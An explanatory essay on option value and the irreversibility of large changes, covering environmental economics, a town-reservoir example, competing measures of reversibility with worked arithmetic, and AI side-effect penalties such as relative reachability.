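# Option value and the irreversibility of large changes

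## The argument for waiting before a large change

Option value, in economics and decision theory, is the worth of still having a choice available later. People appeal to it when they put off a step that they might regret and could not easily reverse. Nobody can wholly undo an action, but people can undo some actions far more fully and easily than others. Many people think large changes are the hardest to undo, and often conclude that a society should put them off while it learns more.

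Suppose the council of a growing town can dam a river this year and flood the valley above the town for a reservoir, or leave the valley alone and face the same choice in ten years. The reservoir would bring water and power, but the valley has farms, an old wood and a good stretch of river. Nobody on the council knows how much water the town will need, or how much its people will come to care about the wood.

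A council that had to make a final decision this year on whether to build a reservoir in the valley would normally compare expected values. The expected value of a choice is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The reservoir is worth a great deal if the town doubles in size and little if the young move away. The council estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the reservoir's worth in that case, and adds the results. It then does the same for leaving the valley alone and picks the option with the larger sum.

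But the council does not have to settle it for good. If it leaves the valley alone now, it can decide in ten years with a new census and a survey of the wood in hand. The value of information is how much better the council can expect to do by choosing after it learns something instead of before. This is also roughly the most the council should pay to learn it. A finding that could not change the decision, however it came out, has no value in this sense, even if it is interesting. *Option value*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), associates the value of information with knowledge that someone buys, such as a hydrologist's report, and option value with knowledge that arrives with time.

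More exactly, option value is the expected value of having the choice available later. It usually comes from learning, but not always. Suppose the council knew for certain that the town would need the water in ten years and no sooner. Being able to build later would still be valuable, because the town could keep its valley in the meantime, even though nobody would have learned anything. Quasi-option value is the part of the value of waiting that comes from learning before an irreversible choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes it as a conditional value of information. The survey of the wood is valuable only if the council has not yet flooded the valley, because afterward the council cannot act on the results.

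Economists use these names loosely, and many, including Fisher, call the quantity that comes from learning simply "option value". The name matters less than the fact that this value is conditional on having waited. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, note that the conditional value is never smaller than the value of information in the decision as a whole, and can be larger. For example, the survey might be worth a lot to a council that had waited, even if the town needs the water so badly that no sensible council would wait. A positive quasi-option value therefore strengthens the case for waiting but doesn't prove that waiting is the better choice.

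Suppose that the council floods the valley and comes to regret it. Undoing the mistake could mean returning the valley to its state on the day the dam's gates closed. It could also mean bringing the valley to the state it would have reached by now without the dam, with some farms gone and the wood older. Either can serve as the baseline, which is the state, or the course of events without the action, that a reversal is meant to restore. Anyone who calls a change reversible has some baseline in mind, so two people who agree on all the facts about a drained reservoir can still disagree about whether the flooding has been reversed if their baselines differ.

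Removing the dam would not by itself restore the valley, as Fisher and Krutilla explain. Water soaks into the banks while the reservoir is full, and when the level drops the banks can slump and slide, as they did at the Brownlee Reservoir in the upper reaches of Hells Canyon, in the western United States. A river that carries much silt drops it where the current slows, burying the valley floor, and the plants and animals that move in are different from those that lived there before. How much this matters depends on what people wanted from the valley. A replanted valley may do nearly as well for people who wanted somewhere to camp. Better restoration technique will do little for those who valued the valley because nobody had disturbed it, whom Fisher and Krutilla compare to a collector who learns that a painting is a copy.

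The reversal loss is the total loss from a mistake, even with the best response to it. In the valley, it includes the harm done in the meantime (farmers moved out, years without the river), the cost of taking down the dam and dealing with the silt, and the loss of anything that can't be restored. Draining the valley may cost more than the restoration is worth. In that case, the best response is to leave the dam standing, and the reversal loss is the loss from keeping it.

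Waiting can also be a mistake. If the council waits and the town turns out to have needed the water all along, it can still build the reservoir, and most of the loss is ten years without one. Fisher and Krutilla find a starker imbalance at Yellowstone, whose geysers could in principle drive power stations. Congress can repeal the law that protects the park, but if engineers drew off the hot water for long enough, underground pressure would fall, the geysers would stop, and no known technique would restart them.

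### Where the idea comes from

Disputes over damming real valleys prompted much of this thinking. In 1906 San Francisco asked the federal government for permission to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, in Yosemite, and won it after a seven-year fight. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, recounts how the forester Gifford Pinchot asked Congress to weigh the advantages of leaving the valley wild against those of using it for the city. That comparison left out the option of deciding later, which economists began to consider in the 1960s. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, considered national parks, hospitals and city transport, which people use seldom and unpredictably and which are expensive or impossible to restart after they close. Someone who may never visit a park can still gain from being able to, and entrance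 fees don't capture that gain. Economists later tied this first notion of option value to people's dislike of risk, which quasi-option value does not depend on. In 1967, as Banzhaf tells it, John Krutilla drew on Weisbrod to argue that preserving a landscape leaves development possible, while developing it rules out preservation. That same year the US Supreme Court sent a licence for another dam, in Hells Canyon, back to the Federal Power Commission and told it to consider, among other things, whether the public would be better off if construction waited.

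The first formal results appeared in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that when an activity's environmental costs are uncertain, efficient policy will restrict the activity in some important cases. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned motorway around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a parallel theory of when firms should invest, and Fisher showed that the two theories were formally equivalent. The effective altruism movement then applied the idea beyond land and factories. The EA Forum entry lists arguments from option value for reducing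 existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects), for choices that the movement makes as a community, and for choosing one career over another.

### The five premises

Stated generally, the argument for waiting runs as follows.

1. People can undo any change only in part, and at a cost.
2. The reversal loss rises with the size of the change, and faster than the benefit does.
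3. The people deciding will learn something relevant before they must choose.
4. Waiting costs little and leaves the choice open.
5. Those who choose later will use the knowledge well.

So people should delay large changes.

The size of a change here means how much of the world it alters, in extent, intensity or the number affected. The argument for waiting is about when to make a large change, so a council that accepts it may still flood a valley eventually.

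A small piece of algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the change is a mistake, and *L* the reversal loss if it is one. Let *D* be the delay cost, which is the benefit given up by acting later instead of now, when acting turns out to be right. Suppose also that the wait settles whether the change is a mistake, and that people then act on the answer. Waiting saves them *L* if the change is a mistake and costs them *D* if it is not. In expected value, then, waiting is better when

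*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Without the premise that undoing is always partial and costly, *L* could be zero. The council could flood the valley and drain it at no cost if that proved to be a mistake. It would have no reason to wait, and some reason to hurry, because it would collect the water in the meantime. Fisher and Krutilla describe decisions close to this. A manufacturer who makes too much of a product one month makes less the next, and the error costs very little. If he builds too large a factory, he cannot easily get his money back. Neither decision can literally be undone, but only the factory gives him much reason to hesitate. Partial recovery is also common. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may one day replace it and look much the same, but with a different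 ecology.

The premise covers every change, from a garden pond to a dam, so the argument for treating large changes differently depends on the claim about size, and the words "faster than the benefit" are essential to that claim. Suppose one reservoir is ten times as large as another, supplies ten times the water, and would cause ten times the loss if building it proved a mistake. If the probability of a mistake is the same for both and the loss from delay grows in proportion to the benefit, both sides of the inequality grow tenfold, and the council should wait before building the large reservoir only if it should also wait before building the small one. If *L* grows faster than *D*, the council might do best to build a small reservoir at once and put off a large one.

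Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist whom Banzhaf quotes, illustrated how losses might come to exceed gains. He described a neighbourhood with six vacant lots where children play ball. Building a house on the first lot may well be progress, and so may building on the second, and even on the fifth. Leopold thought building on the sixth would be stupidity, because the last house, though identical to the others, takes away the only place left to play. Fisher and Krutilla make a similar point about animals. The death of one member of a species matters little while the others can breed, but when the last pair able to breed dies, the genetic information needed to produce more is lost.

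The council has reason to wait if it can learn something in the meantime. If the next ten years bring no news about the town's needs or the worth of the wood, the council will then face the same choice with the same *p*, and the town will have gone without water for nothing. Fisher states that the option to postpone an investment has value in these models only because the investor learns about future returns by waiting. The OECD chapter likewise finds no gain in delay where nobody can resolve the ignorance. The knowledge must also arrive in time and be relevant, meaning that some possible finding would change the decision. Finally, the council must be able to gain it while waiting. If the only way to find out how a dam affects the river is to build one, waiting ten years will teach the council little about that effect.

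The premise about cost makes two claims, and either can fail while the other holds. For a town in the middle of a drought, the delay cost *D* is large, and the inequality may favour building even if a mistake would be serious. In another town, *D* may be small, but waiting could still remove the option to build, because people build houses in the valley or a neighbouring city claims the river first. Delay can also do lasting damage, as in the OECD chapter's example of climate change. Governments that postpone cutting emissions avoid spending money they could not recover, but the planet warms while they wait. They have to compare two irreversible losses, and it is not obvious which course keeps more options open.

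The last premise concerns the people who will make the later choice. In the model Fisher sets out, whoever decides in the second period chooses the best option given what has been learned, using the same measure of benefit as in the first. A town council may not do this, because in ten years it will have other members, who may not read the survey, may owe their seats to a construction firm, or may care about different things. If they would flood the valley whatever the survey found, the survey has no value for the decision, and waiting only postpones the flooding. If later councils would instead refuse to build even on overwhelming evidence that the town needs the water, a decision to wait is in practice a decision never to build, and today's council should weigh it as one.

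## In what sense every action is irreversible

The argument for waiting starts from the premise that people can undo any change only in part, and only with effort or expense. Every action is also literally irreversible, because nobody can change the fact that it happened or remove all its effects. This is as true of buttering a slice of toast as of damming a valley, so anyone who cites literal irreversibility as a reason to hesitate before building a dam has to explain why it is not also a reason to hesitate before buttering toast.

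### Three grounds for the claim

One reason to call every action irreversible is that nobody can change the past. If a council floods a valley and drains it ten years later, the valley was still under water for those ten years. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. Delay is irreversible in the same way. In his other example, an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, so the oil is not there when people could have used it. A council that leaves its valley alone for ten years can't get those years back either.

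Another reason to call every action irreversible is that its effects spread further than anyone can trace. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, gives the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all the weather on Earth a year later. If a wingbeat's effects reach that far, a dam's cannot reach much further, so the spread of effects does not separate large actions from small ones. It doesn't help anyone choose between actions either. In the comments on *Reversible changes* (2019), a post by Stuart Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, Donald Hobson argued that the chance that a small movement will cause a hurricane is balanced by the chance that it will prevent one. The chances would not balance for a robot that had worked out exactly how to twitch its elbow to cause a hurricane, but that robot would have traced the effect.

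The last ground for calling every action irreversible comes from physics. Real processes produce entropy, which is roughly a measure of how widely energy and matter have dispersed, and reducing it in one place produces more of it elsewhere. Uffink notes in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* that Max Planck was a prominent proponent of the view that the second law of thermodynamics expresses the irreversibility of all natural processes. The amount of entropy an action produces affects how much work some repairs take, but ranking actions by entropy would be a poor guide to caution. Boiling a full kettle produces more entropy than burning a one-page letter, even if the letter is the only one that somebody's mother ever wrote. Sitting still produces entropy too, because a resting body gives off heat.

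Literal irreversibility therefore gives no reason for caution by itself, because a reason to wait must rest on some difference between waiting and acting, and both are literally irreversible. The fact that something is gone for good also doesn't show that its loss matters. An afternoon of tennis, for example, may have no reversal loss. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, asks why people worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about filling in a local pond, when the loss of the pond might be just as irreversible.

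Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, observe that in one sense every change is irreversible, because time does not run backward, and in another sense none is, because with enough time, energy and resources someone could in principle undo the effects. These statements don't conflict, because they use different ideas of undoing, but neither distinguishes one change from another. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, considers the objection that the notion of irreversibility is therefore empty, and replies that a sensible conception of it avoids this problem. Such a conception has to specify how closely the restored state must resemble the old one.

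### The bucket of water

Armstrong took up that question because of a problem in designing robots. A designer who gives a robot a goal wants it to reach the goal without wrecking things on the way, but cannot list everything it should leave alone. One proposal is to penalise the robot for changes that are hard to reverse. Armstrong doubted that a designer could do this without telling the robot something about what people value.

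In his example, the robot can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the front of the pool, and its water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. If people care only about having roughly that much water, the kick is perfectly reversible, since anyone can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, reversing the kick will take a lot of difficult work. If they care about the original water molecules, nobody can reverse it.

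The kick, the bucket and the pool are the same in each case, and only what people want from the water differs. It might be ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath someone's adored husband took before he died. Armstrong concludes that all but a tiny set of our actions are irreversible, but that an action is reversible in practice when people can return to a state similar enough to the old one that they don't care about the difference.

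As with the replanted valley, then, a complete physical description of an action doesn't settle how reversible the action is.

### Relative reachability

Researchers had already proposed ways to define the notion formally. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, set out one called relative reachability in *AI Safety* (2018). She wanted to penalize an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) for side effects, meaning disruptions it does not need to cause to reach its objective. For example, breaking a vase is a side effect if a robot carrying boxes could have walked around it, but breaking eggs is not a side effect if the robot is making an omelette.

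The obvious way to discourage irreversible actions is to penalize an agent for making its starting state unreachable. Krakovna tested this penalty in a small simulated world where an agent has to get past a box that it can move only by pushing. A short path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. On either path, the agent cannot return both itself and the box to where they started, so both paths receive the maximum penalty and the agent has no incentive to take the longer one. Literal irreversibility likewise fails to rank actions, because every action is irreversible in that sense.

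Krakovna's remedy was to consider every state the agent might later want to reach, and to compare how reachable each one is now with how reachable it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The penalty adds up the shortfalls:

penalty = the sum, over all states *s*, of max(0, *R*₀(*s*) − *R*₁(*s*)).

Here *R*₀(*s*) is how reachable the state *s* would have been without the agent's action, and *R*₁(*s*) is how reachable it is after the action. In the simplest version, reachability is 1 if the agent can get to the state and 0 if it can't. A finer version also accounts for time by setting reachability to γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps needed and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

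Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent that leaves a vase alone could reach some state with the vase intact in two steps. That state has a reachability of 0.81. If the agent breaks the vase and needs twenty steps to reach the state because the vase must be repaired, the reachability falls to about 0.12, and this state adds 0.69 to the penalty. If nobody can repair the vase, the state adds the full 0.81. Each further irreversible action makes more states unreachable and adds to the penalty, so an agent that has had to break some eggs still has a reason not to break the vase. In the world with the box, the agent with this penalty took the longer path.

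Krakovna's baseline is what would have happened without the action. If the baseline were the starting state, an agent would have an incentive to stop people eating their lunch, since that is irreversible too. Under her baseline, people eat their lunch anyway, so the agent has no such incentive. She acknowledged that "doing nothing" is hard to define outside a simulation, that a realistic setting has far too many states to check, and that people may care about some effects that leave every option open.

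### Whether a measure can do without human values

Alex Turner had proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation, which measures how well an agent could still achieve many different goals, including the goal of reaching a particular state. He thought Armstrong had misunderstood its purpose. Turner wanted an agent that would not catastrophically take power away from people, so that they could still get it to do what they want. He was not trying to work out what people would count as a small change, and he said that literal reversibility mattered little to his method. In the example, the robot would walk around the bucket, because kicking it would disturb most of the goals the robot might have pursued, and leaving it alone carried no real risk.

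Armstrong agreed about this particular pool. But sometimes kicking the bucket is harmless, and sometimes the robot has to kick it to do anything useful. A robot that avoided every possible irreversible harm would never move. He argued that only human preferences distinguish these cases from those in which the robot must not kick it.

Krakovna thought the talk of molecules had distracted people from Armstrong's main objection. In her restatement, a measure that uses no information about human preferences may assign the same penalty for kicking the water bucket whether or not the water matters to anyone. Armstrong called her version an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent, but said he and Armstrong had a deeper disagreement about what needed to be done.

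Two commenters tried to derive the difference from facts alone. Michael Cohen suggested that for most goals, a new bucket with the same salts would work as well as the old one, so kicking the bucket would set those goals back by roughly the cost of remaking the mixture. The penalty would therefore be larger for an expensive mixture than for a cheap one, with no need to consult human preferences. Cohen was very unsure whether Turner's measure worked this way. If it did, it would protect the industrial water but do little for the bath water, because hardly any goals in a broad collection would depend on the molecules from one man's bath.

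Hobson looked to the consequences instead. Suppose that someone will later pour the bucket into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts are slightly wrong. Water that looks the same can then lead to very different futures. Hobson imagined giving the robot an hour to act and another hour to undo its actions. A designer would then compare the resulting world with the one that would have existed had the robot done nothing, using the quantities that best predict what happens next, such as a system's total energy or the positions of its largest objects. The position of a single atom would not count. He offered this as a rough sketch and said he would not be surprised if nothing of the kind worked.

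Armstrong replied that what people accept as the same state varies too much for this. Someone who needs any liquid will accept purple-tinted alcohol, but for someone mourning the husband, any change to the water is irreversible. Hobson's test explains why the robot should leave the reactor's water alone. Its result for the bath water is awkward, because a robot that secretly refilled the bucket from the pool would change almost nothing that helps to predict the future. Many people would still say that the mourner had lost something, and their disagreement with those who would say that an unnoticed swap does no harm is about values.

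Even then, Krakovna did not insist on a neutral measure. She pointed out that if a fire has broken out at the far end of the pool, the designer can give the penalty a low weight compared with the goal, and the robot will kick the bucket. The designer can also weight some states or goals more than others, perhaps inferring the weights from the way people have already arranged their surroundings. She asked only that a measure need less information about human preferences than a full account of them would. Armstrong said that, in that case, they agreed completely. He argued that people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact, so a designer needs only part of those values.

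By 2021 Krakovna had gone a little further, telling AXRP that it was probably not possible to construct a measure that was both useful and independent of human values. She credited this point to another researcher, Rohin Shah. She was not sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she agreed that it showed a measure would need some information about preferences. Designers could put that information into the weights or into the way they describe the states. If the description of a state lists every molecule, kicking the bucket makes every state in which it holds the old water unreachable. If the description lists only litres, the kick makes no state unreachable, as long as someone can refill the bucket. The formula is the same in both cases, so whoever writes the description decides what counts as restoring the earlier state.

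### Reversible for whom, and by when

People differ in what they can restore and in what they want restored, so Pols and Romijn treat reversibility as a relation between a change and the people it affects, which depends on their capacities, resources and values. When fertile soil erodes quickly, it matters to a farming community whether they can get it back within a human timescale. It doesn't help them that the soil is physically restorable or will return on a geological timescale. A national government might be able to restore the soil when the community cannot. A financial setback can also leave people unable to repair a loss they could easily have repaired before, even though the loss is no larger.

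On this view, very few changes are fully reversible or fully irreversible. A change's degree of reversibility is how fully, cheaply and quickly someone can undo it in the respects one cares about. Changes can differ in degree of reversibility even though all of them are literally irreversible, so this degree can give a council a reason to treat one change differently from another.

The word still has several meanings, however, and writers do not always say which one they intend. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense in writing on sustainable development and the precautionary principle (a family of rules for acting against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proven it). For each sense, Manson asks what it applies to and whether it only describes a thing or also partly evaluates it. *The concepts of irreversibility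 and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) holds that the thermodynamic sense applies to matter, processes and systems everywhere and is purely descriptive. Calling the mixing of two gases irreversible, for example, does not imply that the mixing is bad.

Buhr and colleagues found that environmental scientists often use "irreversible" differently, to describe a change from which a system cannot return to some baseline. The scientists usually imply that the change is bad, and sometimes mean to warn people. Philosophers call a term that both describes and evaluates, such as "cruel", a "thick" concept. A reader who takes "irreversible" as a neutral finding may therefore miss a judgement about what is worth keeping.

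Their evidence comes from a systematic review of natural-science articles on human-caused environmental changes. The team searched three databases twice in 2023 and collected 14,705 records after removing duplicates. Two reviewers screened titles, abstracts and keywords, using a machine-learning tool to put the articles most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after about a third of the records, when they judged that they had reached saturation. That left 996 articles for full-text review. In 91 of them, published between 1997 and 2023, "reversible", "irreversible" or a related noun played a key part in the argument, the rationale for the research or the description of the results.

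Of those 91 articles, 68 (74.7 percent) neither defined nor explained the terms. More than half of the 91 used them as a main criterion or category of the research. The omission matters less where specialists agree on an unwritten definition, but outside readers, including officials, may not share it. The figure also covers only part of the literature and does not show how carefully economists or philosophers use the word. The reviewers searched for articles in English, left out books and research centred on human well-being, and did not look for near-synonyms such as "irretrievable".

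Buhr and colleagues also separate categorical from relative irreversibility. A change is categorically irreversible if it cannot be reversed at all, as with extinction. It is relatively irreversible if people cannot reverse it on the scale of time or space that concerns them, though it might reverse on a larger one. A melted ice sheet, for example, could return over geological time, but not within the lifetime of anyone now alive. The reviewers note that even categorical irreversibility may depend partly on technology, since some people claim they will be able to bring extinct species back.

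Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend on the timescale chosen. Two influential studies in the sample contrast a political horizon of less than a hundred years with an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000. In its fifth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, called a disturbed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took. Its sixth assessment instead compares natural recovery time with "the time scale of interest". Suppose a town pollutes a lake over ten years and the lake would need two hundred to recover naturally. The damage is irreversible under the earlier definition. Under the later one, it is irreversible for a council that plans twenty years ahead, but reversible for someone concerned with the next ten thousand years. Both definitions consider only natural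 recovery, so the damage could count as irreversible even if the town could clean the lake in a year at little expense.

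## Measuring how reversible a change is

One way to measure the reversibility of a change is by the cost of undoing it. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, define the reversibility of a decision to leave one state for another as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning. If a town pollutes its lake, for example, doubling the cost of cleaning it up halves the reversibility. If the lake can't be cleaned at all, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero.

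The direct cost of reversing a change covers only the reversal itself. If developers had built on Sequoia National Park in California, the direct cost of undoing the development would include demolishing the buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the taxes that the displaced businesses would have paid.

Schubert and Garfinkel wanted to help the effective altruism movement make decisions such as whether to ally with a political party. They thought the movement could easily become political but might struggle to become apolitical again. A movement that stays out of party politics can therefore still take many of the opportunities open to a political one, such as working with an influential group of activists, because it can change if it needs to. A political movement cannot so easily go back to recruiting people of every persuasion. They recommend the measure partly because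 people can judge it quickly, and they acknowledge that it is only one of the things that determine option value.

Measuring reversibility by the ability to return to an earlier state leaves out any harm done before the return. Somebody also has to decide how closely the result must match the earlier state, because if the match had to be perfect, every decision would have a reversibility of zero.

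A council could avoid that difficulty by counting only the cost of restoring the things directly involved in an action. These are easier to list than the consequences, and restoring them often reverses the consequences too. Once somebody mends a broken pump, people can again do everything they used it for. But effects can spread further, and then restoring those things isn't enough. If a lock-keeper floods a village by opening the wrong sluice, he can close it in a minute at no cost, but the village will still be flooded.

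Another approach is to ask how much of a change would remain after people came to regret it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) treats reversibility as the expected extent to which an action's effects would fade once people stopped sustaining them, or could be undone if people tried. An effect here is a difference from what would have happened without the action.

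Suppose campaigners persuade politicians to take an interest in an issue, thinking this will probably do good, but later conclude that it did harm and stop. Their effect may fade, either because other business pushes the issue off the politicians' agenda or because the politicians would have become interested by then anyway. The campaigners could also try to undo it, for example by explaining their change of mind to academics they had won over. MichaelA expects fading to matter more than such efforts, having found it hard to think of any that would achieve much without misleading people or doing something else that seemed wrong.

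This measure accounts for changes that undo themselves, which the cost of returning may not. But it uses what would have happened without the action as its baseline, which won't suit everyone. *Persistence and reversibility* (Eckerström Liedholm, 2019) gives the example of planting a forest in a field where one would have grown 25 years later anyway. After 25 years, the planting no longer makes a difference, but a farmer who wants the field back still has a forest.

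Climate scientists judge whether a change is irreversible by comparing its natural recovery time with a chosen time scale. This gives only a yes or a no, so a lake that needs thirty years to recover and one that needs three thousand can both count as irreversible. Giving the recovery time in years would at least distinguish them.

### The fraction worth undoing

Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, which studies how to improve the lives of wild animals, defines reversibility as the fraction of an action's effects that people should undo if it turns out badly. He imagines damming a river to create wetland and then regretting it. Removing the dam is easy, and 95 percent of the flooded land drains at once. The rest lies in hollows, and draining them would require heavy machinery to dig canals. If the money would do more good elsewhere, people should leave the ponds, and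 the dam was 95 percent reversible. *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, his talk based on the report, compares this to cleaning up spilled flour. Most of it is easy to get off the floor, and it would be odd to call the spill irreversible because the last particle is nearly impossible to find.

In symbols, the best fraction *f* is the one that maximises

*f* × *V* − *C*(*f*) × *E*.

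Here *V* is the value of a complete reversal, *C*(*f*) is the cost of undoing the fraction *f*, and *E* is how much good each unit spent would do in its next best use.

Suppose a complete reversal is worth 100, so that undoing a fraction *f* brings a benefit of 100*f*. Suppose also that the cost, counted in the same units, is −*k* ln(1 − *f*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is a number that sets how expensive the work is. With this cost, each halving of what remains costs the same amount, about 0.69*k*, and removing the last trace would cost infinitely much. The net benefit is

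100*f* + *k* ln(1 − *f*).

As *f* rises, the benefit grows at a constant rate of 100, while the cost grows at an increasing rate of *k*/(1 − *f*). The council should stop when the two rates are equal, at *f* = 1 − *k*/100. The best fraction is 95 percent if *k* is 5 and 50 percent if *k* is 50. If *k* is 100 or more, the work is not worth starting.

The fraction does not include the cost of undoing the change. When *k* is 5, undoing 95 percent costs about 15 and leaves harm worth 5, for a total loss of 20. When *k* is 50, undoing half costs about 35 and leaves harm worth 50, for a total loss of 85. A change that is "50 percent reversible" in this sense is therefore nearly as bad as one that nobody can undo, where the loss would be 100.

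The fraction also depends on how much harm the change does. Suppose the dam with *k* = 50 does 1,000 worth of harm instead of 100, and the drainage work costs the same as before. The best fraction rises from 50 to 95 percent, because more of the land is worth draining. By this measure the dam is much more reversible, even though the total loss after the best response rises from 85 to 200.

The formula also assumes that undoing each further percent of a change is worth as much as undoing the one before. That may be about right for drained land, but it would be wrong for a weir that stops every fish until workers have taken down most of it.

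### A mural and a flower bed

These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose a council commissions a mural for the library wall and plants a flower bed on a roundabout, and residents immediately dislike both. The mural would last twenty years, but the council can remove it for 1,000. Removing the flower bed would cost 2,000 because workers would have to close the road, but the plants will die within a year and grass will take over. Each does harm that residents value at 50 a month while it is there, and the flower bed lasts the full twelve months.

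| Measure | Mural | Flower bed | More reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal of the direct cost of removal (Schubert and Garfinkel) | 1/1,000 | 1/2,000 | Mural |
| Effect left after a year of fading alone (MichaelA) | All | None | Flower bed |
| Fraction worth undoing (Eckerström Liedholm) | 100% | 0% | Mural |
| Recovers unaided within two years | No | Yes | Flower bed |
| Reversal loss | 1,000 | 600 | Flower bed |

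The mural is more reversible by direct cost because it is cheaper to remove. But that measure doesn't specify how soon the roundabout must return to grass. If the council can wait a year, the flower bed costs nothing to reverse, and its reversibility has no upper limit. Oddly, the flower bed scores zero on the fraction worth undoing, because it will soon be gone and the council has no reason to pay to remove it.

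Reversal loss is what a mistake still costs after the best response to it, and it depends on how much the residents mind the mistake. If living with it costs them 50 a month, the best response to the flower bed is to put up with it for a year, at a cost of 600, and the best response to the mural is to remove it for 1,000. At 100 a month, the flower bed costs 1,200 and the mural still costs 1,000, so the flower bed now has the larger reversal loss.

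### Why reversal loss combines them

The reversal loss combines what the other measures capture separately. The direct cost of returning counts as the cost of undoing the change. Recovery time and fading affect the harm in the meantime, and the fraction left alone affects the value of whatever is never restored. The council can use the total to compare a cheap repair that takes decades with an expensive one that takes a week.

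Eckerström Liedholm comes close to this quantity when he calculates the overall value of an action. His formula counts a bad outcome as the harm it does minus what the best reversal would recover. For the dam with *k* = 5, that is 100 minus 80, or 20, as before. He also multiplies the recoverable amount by the probability of a bad outcome to get the value of finding out, after acting, that the action was a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is one in five, finding out is worth 16 when *k* is 5 and about 3 when *k* is 50. So it makes sense to spend more on monitoring a change when reversing it would recover more.

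Reversal loss also handles uncertainty better. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the mural's paint has soaked into the stone, so that removing it would cost 50,000 instead of 1,000. The expected cost of removal is then 5,900. Averaging the two reciprocals gives a figure that corresponds to a cost of only about 1,110, which almost hides the risk. If the paint might be impossible to remove, the expected direct cost is infinite, which is no help either. But the council could limit its loss by leaving the mural where it is, which would cost 12,000 over twenty years at 50 a month. With a nine in ten chance of losing 1,000 and a one in ten chance of losing 12,000, the expected reversal loss is 2,100.

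The reversal loss is a total, so it can be high just because a change does a lot of harm quickly, as with the sluice that the keeper closes in a minute. To compare how reversible two changes of different sizes are, a council could divide each loss by the harm that would follow if nobody responded. This gives 20 percent for the dam with *k* = 5 and 85 percent for the one with *k* = 50. To decide whether to wait, however, the council needs the total, because that is the loss that waiting avoids if the change would have been a mistake.

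However, reversal loss is harder to estimate, because the council has to estimate the harm as well as get a contractor's quote. It also has to choose a baseline, decide whose losses count, and predict who will be able to respond. Eckerström Liedholm points out that even if humanity becomes much more capable, the people who care about wild animals may have little influence over what happens to those animals.

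### Persistence, recovery and compensation

Persistence is how long the effects of an action last if nobody sustains or reverses them. Filling a bird feeder has low persistence, even if someone keeps it full for years, because each filling lasts only a short time. Eckerström Liedholm instead uses the word for the expected duration of an action's effects, which is shorter if someone is likely to reverse them. He calls the duration without human intervention "persistence in the face of natural processes".

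Changes that last a long time without help are often hard to undo, but not always. The effect of nicarbazin, a contraceptive for pigeons, has low persistence and is easy to reverse, because the birds start breeding again a few days after people stop feeding it to them. A firework's explosion has even lower persistence, but nobody can undo it.

A gene drive might be both persistent and reversible. It is a genetic element that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Eckerström Liedholm cites work suggesting that a drive could last for at least a few hundred generations even if it made the animals less fit. Yet scientists might be able to reverse the genetic change by releasing a second drive aimed at the first, although the gene-editing machinery would remain in the population. When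 he wrote in 2019, no method for reversing a drive was ready for use in the wild, and he thought that few changes were both persistent and reversible.

Definitions in climate science sometimes specify how long a change must last but not how costly it must be to reverse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Glossary* defines an abrupt climate change as one that, among other things, lasts or is likely to last for at least a few decades. A change can meet that condition whether or not anyone could pay to end it sooner.

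The reversal loss depends partly on how long a change persists. People can always choose to do nothing, so the loss can't be greater than the harm the change would do if left alone, and that harm depends on how long the change lasts. Persistence matters more if later people may be less capable. A gene drive that today's scientists could recall would stay in the wild if nobody had a laboratory any more.

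A loss can also shrink without anyone reversing the change that caused it. Suppose a council fells an avenue of lime trees that shaded a street. Replanting would reverse the felling after about sixty years. If the stumps sprout, the avenue may recover by itself. Shopkeepers could put up awnings, which would restore the shade but not the trees. The council could also pay the residents, who would still have neither trees nor shade but might feel no worse off overall.

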